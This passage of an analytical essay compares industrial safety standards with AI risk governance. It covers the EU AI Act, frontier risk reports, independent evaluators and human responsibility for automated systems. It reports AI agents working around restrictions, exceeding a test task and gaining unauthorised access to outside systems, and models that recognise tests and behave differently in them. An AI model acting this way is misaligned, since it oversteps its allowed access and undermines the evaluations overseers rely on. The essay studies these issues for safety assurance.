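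This would be simpler under IEC 61508, because analysts ask what happens if the trip goes untested and don't need to find the scheduler on a list. But IEC 61508 applies to a model's developer only if a contract requires it, whereas the Act puts duties on the developer directly. Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* combines the two approaches by using operational design domains to help show that a system meets the Act's high-risk requirements.

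The duties also start at different times. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 25 and 26, to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the model's developer has binding duties without knowing how the model will be used, and most of the duties on the companies that do know have not begun.

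### Risk reports and the people who check them

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have no functional safety standard to follow. They set capability thresholds, test their models against them and increasingly publish their reasoning. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web.

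METR's reviews of several of these reports are the closest thing in the field to a functional safety assessment. METR (2026) examined the February report's argument about AI that automates research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it was persuaded by later evidence that the model couldn't do such research.

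The misalignment section of the August report had a similar reception. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and training. They found the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

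METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again accepted that the risk was low, but METR thought the models of July 15 might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

An assessor under IEC 61508 might record such findings as qualified acceptance. The qualifications matter more than the acceptance, because a weak argument can still seem reassuring after the risk has risen. The disagreement about the threshold is also serious, because a company can't reliably use a threshold to decide when to act if the company and a well-informed outsider can't agree on whether the models have crossed it.

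### How independent the evaluators are

Access improved during 2026. The October review used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire).

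| | Assessor under IEC 61508 | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Rises with the possible harm, up to a separate organisation | Separate nonprofit; Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company | Four separate organisations |
| Access | Everyone involved and all relevant information | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within an agreed scope |
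| Publication | Not required | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | The assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Measured against | The standard's requirements | Mainly the company's own claims | No common standard |
| Power to halt work | Only if the company or the law grants it | None announced | None announced |

Narrow redactions can still remove a great deal. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. A plant's safety assessment is rarely public either, though a regulator such as HSE can demand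 to see it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

The objection about social ties rests on a stricter test of independence than the one in IEC 61508, which accepts even a large firm's own risk unit if its management and resources are separate. METR should pass the IEC 61508 test more easily than such a unit. The objection about authority is stronger. Assessors under IEC 61508 can't shut down a plant either, but a regulator usually can.

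Anthropic's own scaling policy does not fill this gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the criticism that the policy's third version dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The change may be a reasonable business judgement, but it leaves the decision to slow or stop with the company whose work the evaluators are checking.

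In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Trail of Bits, the security company that published Khlaaf's paper, told a US government agency that without legal standards, accountability practices can have a meaningful effect only by assessing claims that developers have already specified.

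Some claims are specific enough to test, such as a company's claim that its monitoring would notice an AI agent misbehaving on its network. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another research group, spent three weeks trying to disprove such a claim at OpenAI and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March. These tests are closer to ordinary functional safety work than a general verdict of "low risk" is, because the testers look for ways a particular safeguard can fail.

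METR has also tried looking at whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. This fits the standards' view that safety depends on an organisation as well as its product. But all four companies took part voluntarily, whereas a company that claims to follow IEC 61508 can't decline to be assessed.

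### Models that recognise tests

The standards assume that a machine behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. A well-known exception is Volkswagen's diesel software, which engineers deliberately programmed to detect emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Some advanced AI models show signs of recognising tests although nobody programmed them to, and they can behave differently when they do. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that this may be more common than it believes.

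Normally, 3,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. But if a model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 are informative, and they support a limit of only one in 100. If it recognises every test, the tests provide no evidence about its behaviour in use, however many there are. Testers usually don't know what share of the tests the model recognises.

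Without a defined intended function, good evaluation results can be open to opposite readings. For example, newer Claude models behaved better than an earlier one in a safety evaluation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagreed about whether training had improved the newer models or they were aware of being evaluated. Cotra raises a similar doubt about alignment benchmarks, since training may have taught models only to do well on them.

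*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth et al., 2025) uses the term *defeater* for a counterargument that a safety case must answer or openly accept as a remaining risk. The possibility that a model recognises when it is being tested is a defeater for almost any case that relies on its good behaviour in tests. Developers can make tests more realistic and compare the results with records of actual use, but this shifts much of the burden from validation to monitoring, which detects failures only after they happen.

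### Agents that take unrequested actions

An *agent* is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, such as a web browser or a company's databases. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026), Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

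Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a more serious case. In nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK institute, a model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards used on publicly released models were off. The true rate under those conditions could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%, but the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would do the same.

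Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents that began with a mistake in the test setup. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The same partner had built all four tests, which safety engineers would call a common cause. Anthropic found three of the incidents in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth while assembling transcripts to share with METR for outside review.

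Anthropic told Congress that such incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked this back, according to criticism relayed by Mowshowitz. An engineer using ISO 21448 wouldn't have to choose one explanation, because the open connection was a triggering condition and the model's readiness to use it was a weakness. Closing the connection prevents a repeat of the same incident, but the model still has the weakness and may use the next open connection.

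Unrequested actions are a problem for hazard analysis because analysts usually start from a function and ask how it could go wrong. For an agent that schedules trip tests, they might list choosing a bad date or no date at all. But if the agent's account in the maintenance system can also close jobs, it could mark a test as done to clear a backlog. An analyst who had listed only scheduling errors would miss this.

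For an agent, it is safer to start from everything its account allows it to do. The chemical company could let the agent propose dates but not close jobs, and could keep the test records in a system the agent can't change. The program that enforces the 12-month limit should read its dates from those records. Otherwise, one false entry by the agent would defeat both the schedule and the safeguard.

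## Responsibility and meaningful human control under the lifecycle

After an accident at the reactor, an investigator could learn from the files who wrote the hazard analysis, who checked it and who authorised the start-up. But their signatures wouldn't prove that they had done the work properly. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* repeats a similar warning from research on military operations, that trusting a process is not the same as exercising meaningful control.

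Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions that help distinguish real control from control that exists only on paper. *Tracing* requires that somebody understands both the system and their own responsibility for it, and *tracking* requires that the system responds to the relevant human reasons.

### Tracing the trip's failure to a person

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires each organisation to appoint one or more competent people with overall responsibility for its lifecycle phases. At the reactor, this could be the engineer who led the hazard analysis. She knows what the trip can do and that others will hold her to account if it doesn't protect them.

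Suppose she overlooked the stirrer, and the vessel burst even though the valve closed on time. Nobody understood the danger, but the tracing condition is still met, because it also covers a person who was in a position to understand it. Her job included asking the chemist questions such as what happens when mixing stops, and she could have asked that one, so she can answer for the mistake.

A plant can still follow the procedure and give responsibility to someone who doesn't understand the danger. "One or more people" allows a production manager who has never heard of the stirrer to accept it, while a chemist who knows the danger assumes that the trip's supplier has dealt with it. The competence rules should prevent that appointment, but only if an assessor tests what the manager knows as well as checking certificates.

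### A detector that nobody can fully explain

Nobody can say why the carmaker's detector misses one particular man in a dark coat. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. He reasoned that makers and operators can't predict what the machines will do, so it would be unfair to hold these people morally responsible, and nobody else is responsible either.

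One reply is that people can be responsible for outcomes they couldn't predict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person knows they are relying on chance, so they can't blame the coin. The manager who releases the detector is in much the same position. The manager can't know who will be hurt, but approved a limit that, in the earlier example, allows about 200 missed pedestrians and ten serious injuries a year across 200,000 cars.

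That reply works less well when the estimated failure rate is wrong. Suppose reflections from wet roads make the detector fail five times as often as the limit allows, and a competent team searched for such problems but missed this one. Unlike a person who tosses a coin, the team didn't know the odds.

Even so, the team knew that some unknown failures remained, and it could choose how hard to keep looking for them. At five times the limit, the fleet would fail to detect nearly three pedestrians a day and seriously injure about one a week. If the carmaker monitors its cars properly, someone should discover the problem within weeks, and leaving the function on after that is a new decision that someone has made. A manager who stops looking for failures after release is more like a drunk driver, who is responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink.

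So Matthias's gap is real but smaller than he feared. It covers only the harm done before anyone could reasonably have known. The law can make the company pay for that harm, because some forms of liability require only that the company helped to cause it, whereas criminal guilt usually requires knowledge and intention. But compensation doesn't satisfy the tracing condition, which is also meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm.

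### An agent that two companies half understand

Tracing fails sooner for the agent that schedules maintenance. Its developer knows that such models sometimes do things nobody asked for, but has never heard of the reactor. The plant's maintenance manager knows he is responsible for the trip, but may overestimate the model.

Suppose both companies do everything their duties require. The developer warns customers about unrequested actions. The plant prevents the agent from closing jobs or delaying the trip's tests, but lets it send messages. A technician asks the agent whether a worn pressure sensor can wait. It answers, based on an old work order, that the trip has a spare, but somebody removed the spare last year. The technician leaves the worn sensor in place, and the trip later fails.

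Nobody had listed technical advice as something the agent might give. The developer knew the model could go beyond its task, and the manager knew the sensor mattered, but no one knew both.

A scholar of military law, Roorda, has argued that good procedure is enough to prevent such gaps. If commanders follow NATO's targeting procedures, they will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend. If they use it anywhere else, they are clearly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require an operator close to the action, and that rules help to make people answerable. But they doubt that a rule can supply the understanding it demands. A general would have to judge:

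- the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, and whether civilians may be nearby;
- whether it can obey the laws of war in that place;
- how much supervision it needs;
- whether staff could switch it off immediately;
- whether an enemy could tamper with it; and
- how well its operators are trained.

The general may still be unable to consider all this, even when ordered to. The same is true of a maintenance manager who has to sign a form declaring the agent suitable.

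Much of this gap comes from how the two companies organise their work, so they could narrow it. They could run the agent on a year of old messages, add the developer's reports of incidents elsewhere, and give the results to one manager who can switch the agent off. That takes weeks of skilled work, and a plant that bought the agent to save a planner's salary may not want to pay for it.

### Reasons that the standards leave out

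Safety standards handle reasons to avoid injury well, and IEC 61508 also covers harm to the environment. ISO 26262 covers only harm to people, so a fault that polluted a river but injured no one would get a severity rating of zero.

Many other reasons never enter the analysis. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a hiring system that scores video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on current employees' interviews and performance reviews, and neither the employer nor the applicant gets an explanation of the score. A functional safety engineer would find no hazardous event here because nobody is physically injured, so the system could reject every applicant with a stammer and still meet its safety requirements.

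An overall safety figure can also conceal unfairness. Suppose 1% of the people a car meets use wheelchairs, and its detector misses one in 50 of them. If it misses only one in 1,240 other people, it still meets an overall limit of one in 1,000, although a wheelchair user is about 25 times as likely to be missed. ISO 21448 offers some protection because it doesn't allow any known scenario to create an unreasonable risk for specific road users. But this scenario becomes known only if someone measures the miss rate for wheelchair users separately.

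Safety can conflict with privacy, because watching a driver's gaze and keeping pictures of pedestrians both help a carmaker find dangerous errors. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that pedestrians become involved with an automated car without choosing to. A standards committee could reasonably argue that privacy belongs in other laws. The carmaker would then have to weigh safety against privacy, though it may have assigned them to different departments.

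Tracking also depends on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is therefore culpable. By the same logic, a plant owner who knowingly exposes the neighbours to a high risk is fully in control.

### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

Regulators often set outer limits on risk, and companies choose a level within them. HSE's long-standing guidance sets the limit of tolerable risk at a yearly chance of death of about one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for the public, and the broadly acceptable level at one in a million.

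The reactor's owner tolerates 0.0002 bursts a year. If a burst would kill a particular neighbour one time in four, that neighbour's risk of being killed by one is 0.0002 × 0.25, or one in 20,000 a year. This is within HSE's limit for the public but 50 times the broadly acceptable level. Because the risk lies between those two figures, the owner must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The owner and its consultants make that judgement first, and HSE can challenge it.

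The neighbours have no part in this calculation under IEC 61508, though they may have a say through EU law on major accidents, which lets the public comment on plans for new high-hazard sites. Pedestrians have less influence, because ISO 21448 leaves the acceptance criterion to the carmaker. People whom a general-purpose model might harm have even less influence when the developer sets its own thresholds.

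Proposals from the military debate treat the choice more openly. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) points out that organisations set acceptable risk thresholds, and divide tasks between people and machines, long before engineers write code. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of practices that 49 specialists helped to write, calls risk acceptance a political choice and places it before development, when political and strategic leaders make most of the decisions. That is an improvement on leaving the figure to a contractor, because voters can remove a minister who chooses badly. However, the civilians most at risk from a weapon usually live in another country and have no such vote.

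Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would involve affected people earlier, through interviews and workshops on what a system ought to do. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* proposes giving patients and clinicians a right to a response when a warning sign appears in use, with set obligations for the manufacturer, the deployer and the regulator. A carmaker with a similar duty would have to answer a pedestrian who reported that its car hadn't braked.

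Neither proposal specifies what the number should be. Residents may disagree with each other, and some will want the benefits of a plant without any of its risk. But either proposal would at least require whoever sets the number to defend it to people who bear the risk.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and often the company behind it. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the car's operator but not Uber.

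Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt the rule that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority over a system, and their authority should not exceed their ability to control it. A supervising driver has complete authority, since she can take the wheel at any time. But she is much less able to control the car if she has lost track of the traffic after an hour of watching, or if the car warns her only at the last second. Under the rule, she should then bear less of the responsibility, and the designers who relied on her should bear more.

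The safety standards protect operators to differing degrees. IEC 61508 requires analysts to consider human error, and planners must agree the operating plan with the people who will carry it out, who can then object to a task that nobody could do reliably. ISO 21448 requires developers to deal with foreseeable inattention. ISO 26262 protects operators least, because a carmaker has less work to do if it assumes that the driver will cope.

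Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a related duty in aviation. A pilot should check before flying that the aircraft will allow them to do what they ought to do, and designers should make that check possible. Car buyers can't make a comparable check, because a test drive won't show them whether the warning will come in time.

*Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* (Conn and Bode, 2025) suggests questions to help an investigator decide how far up the chain to look: whether the user had enough training on the interface, could keep up with the information on it, and understood the system's limits. If the answers are no, it may be unreasonable to blame the operator or even the commander, and responsibility may lie with people who made decisions earlier.

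These questions are more useful when asked before an accident. The US Department of Defense has adopted a scale of nine *Human Readiness Levels*, which rate how thoroughly a team has designed and tested a technology for the people who will use it. A project could fail a review because its operators can't cope with the machine, even if the machine itself works. Early research suggests that such levels make teams pay more attention to users, but it hasn't yet shown that they reduce accidents.

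### When nobody holds enough of it

The opposite failure is the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible for the result. Suppose a labelling supplier tells its staff to skip pedestrians who are mostly hidden behind parked cars, because marking them is slow. The data team accepts the pictures, the engineers train a detector on them, and the detector later misses a child stepping out between two cars.

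Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would require two kinds of link between people and outcomes. A *backward link* lets an investigator trace an accident to the decisions that led to it. A *forward link* means that people making a decision know they are morally responsible for its effects.

Safety standards are good for tracing a result back to the decisions behind it. Version records would link the car to the model, the pictures and the labelling instruction, and ISO 26262's interface agreement would help to show which company had the duty to check. The standards do less to help people foresee the effects of their decisions. The supplier's manager thought the instruction was about cost, and nothing in the record would have corrected that belief. The competence rules would help only if companies also applied them to labelling.

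The rule that protects operators can make this problem worse, because it caps each person's responsibility without ensuring that the shares add up to the whole. A company could split a job among twenty people, give each of them little authority, and then argue that each is responsible for very little.

Somebody has to hold the responsibility left over when work is divided, and the best candidate is whoever divided it. The 61508 Association's advice that directors can't delegate responsibility for functional safety management comes close to this. ISO 26262's formal release for production also helps, because somebody has to accept the whole safety case, including the parts other people wrote.

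### Allocating human control directly

The safety standards allocate control to reduce harm, while two other proposals make human control the aim. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues set out four properties that a system should have throughout its life.

| Property | Closest provision in the safety standards | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A *moral operational design domain*, with limits that the system stays within | Operational design domain | What the system ought not to do, even where it can |
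| People and AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other | Training; analysis of foreseeable misuse | A check that driver and car agree on who is in control |
| Responsibility matches authority and ability | Competence rules | A limit on blaming people who couldn't have acted |
| Explicit links between the AI's actions and human decisions | Traceability, logs and named roles | Awareness of responsibility at the time of the decision |

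The first property would make the employer ask whether the hiring system should judge faces at all, a question a hazard analysis would never raise. The properties are harder to audit than a safety requirement, though. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four necessary but not sufficient, and leave open how much of each is enough. An assessor can check whether a blade stops within one second, but not whether a manager was sufficiently aware of being responsible.

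The other proposal, *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024), comes from a research group at the standards body of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). It covers autonomous and intelligent systems, mainly in defence, and aims to determine who is responsible at every stage. The table pairs the framework's nine stages with the nearest parts of IEC 61508.

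| IEEE stage | Nearest part of IEC 61508 |
|---|---|
| 1. Before development | Concept and scope |
| 2. Research and development | Realisation |
| 3. Procurement and acquisition | Mostly left to contracts |
| 4. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Verification and validation |
| 5. Education, training and human-system integration | Competence rules |
| 6. Political and strategic considerations | None |
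| 7. Operational-level command and control | Operation and maintenance planning |
| 8. Tactical employment | Operation |
| 9. Review, reuse or retirement | Modification; decommissioning |

The first stage is broader than its counterpart in IEC 61508 because it includes the reasons for building the system. IEC 61508 starts when someone already wants to build a system, such as a reactor. The framework also has five activities that run through every stage: legal and ethical evaluation, risk assessment, testing and maintenance, attention to the people involved, and transfers of responsibility and knowledge.

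The last of these addresses the tracing problem most directly. Under IEC 61508, one phase passes documents to the next. The IEEE framework would also require the reactor's chemist to make sure the next team understood the danger from the stirrer, and both sides to record who was now responsible for dealing with it. The AutoPractices Project, which builds on the same nine stages, similarly wants developers to make sure people read and understand the documentation on a model's limits. It also asks decision-makers to consider whether routine use of a system will erode human skills, which could leave an operator with authority but without the ability to exercise it.

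Conn and Bode recommend the framework, but they helped write it and don't describe a project in which it prevented a failure. The framework is a plausible list of who should think about what, but people have far less experience using it than using IEC 61508.

*A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (Assaad and Hepworth, 2025) applies a shorter version of the lifecycle to a hypothetical command system that finds threats and suggests responses. The system's designers define the commander's role during planning, and later test the commander along with the machine. If the commander makes no decision, the system takes no further action, so an attack can't go ahead just because someone was distracted. This default would be wrong for the reactor, where doing nothing lets the vessel burst.

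To make the framework easier to use, Assaad and Hepworth reduce the nine stages to four and the five activities to three. They keep legal requirements, the human role and risk assessment, but set ethics aside as too broad and subjective. They also replace the separate activity for transferring responsibility and knowledge with a general instruction to determine who is responsible and keep records. The shorter version would fit more easily into an ordinary engineering project, but a team could complete it by naming the people responsible and keeping full records without making sure that those people understood their responsibilities.
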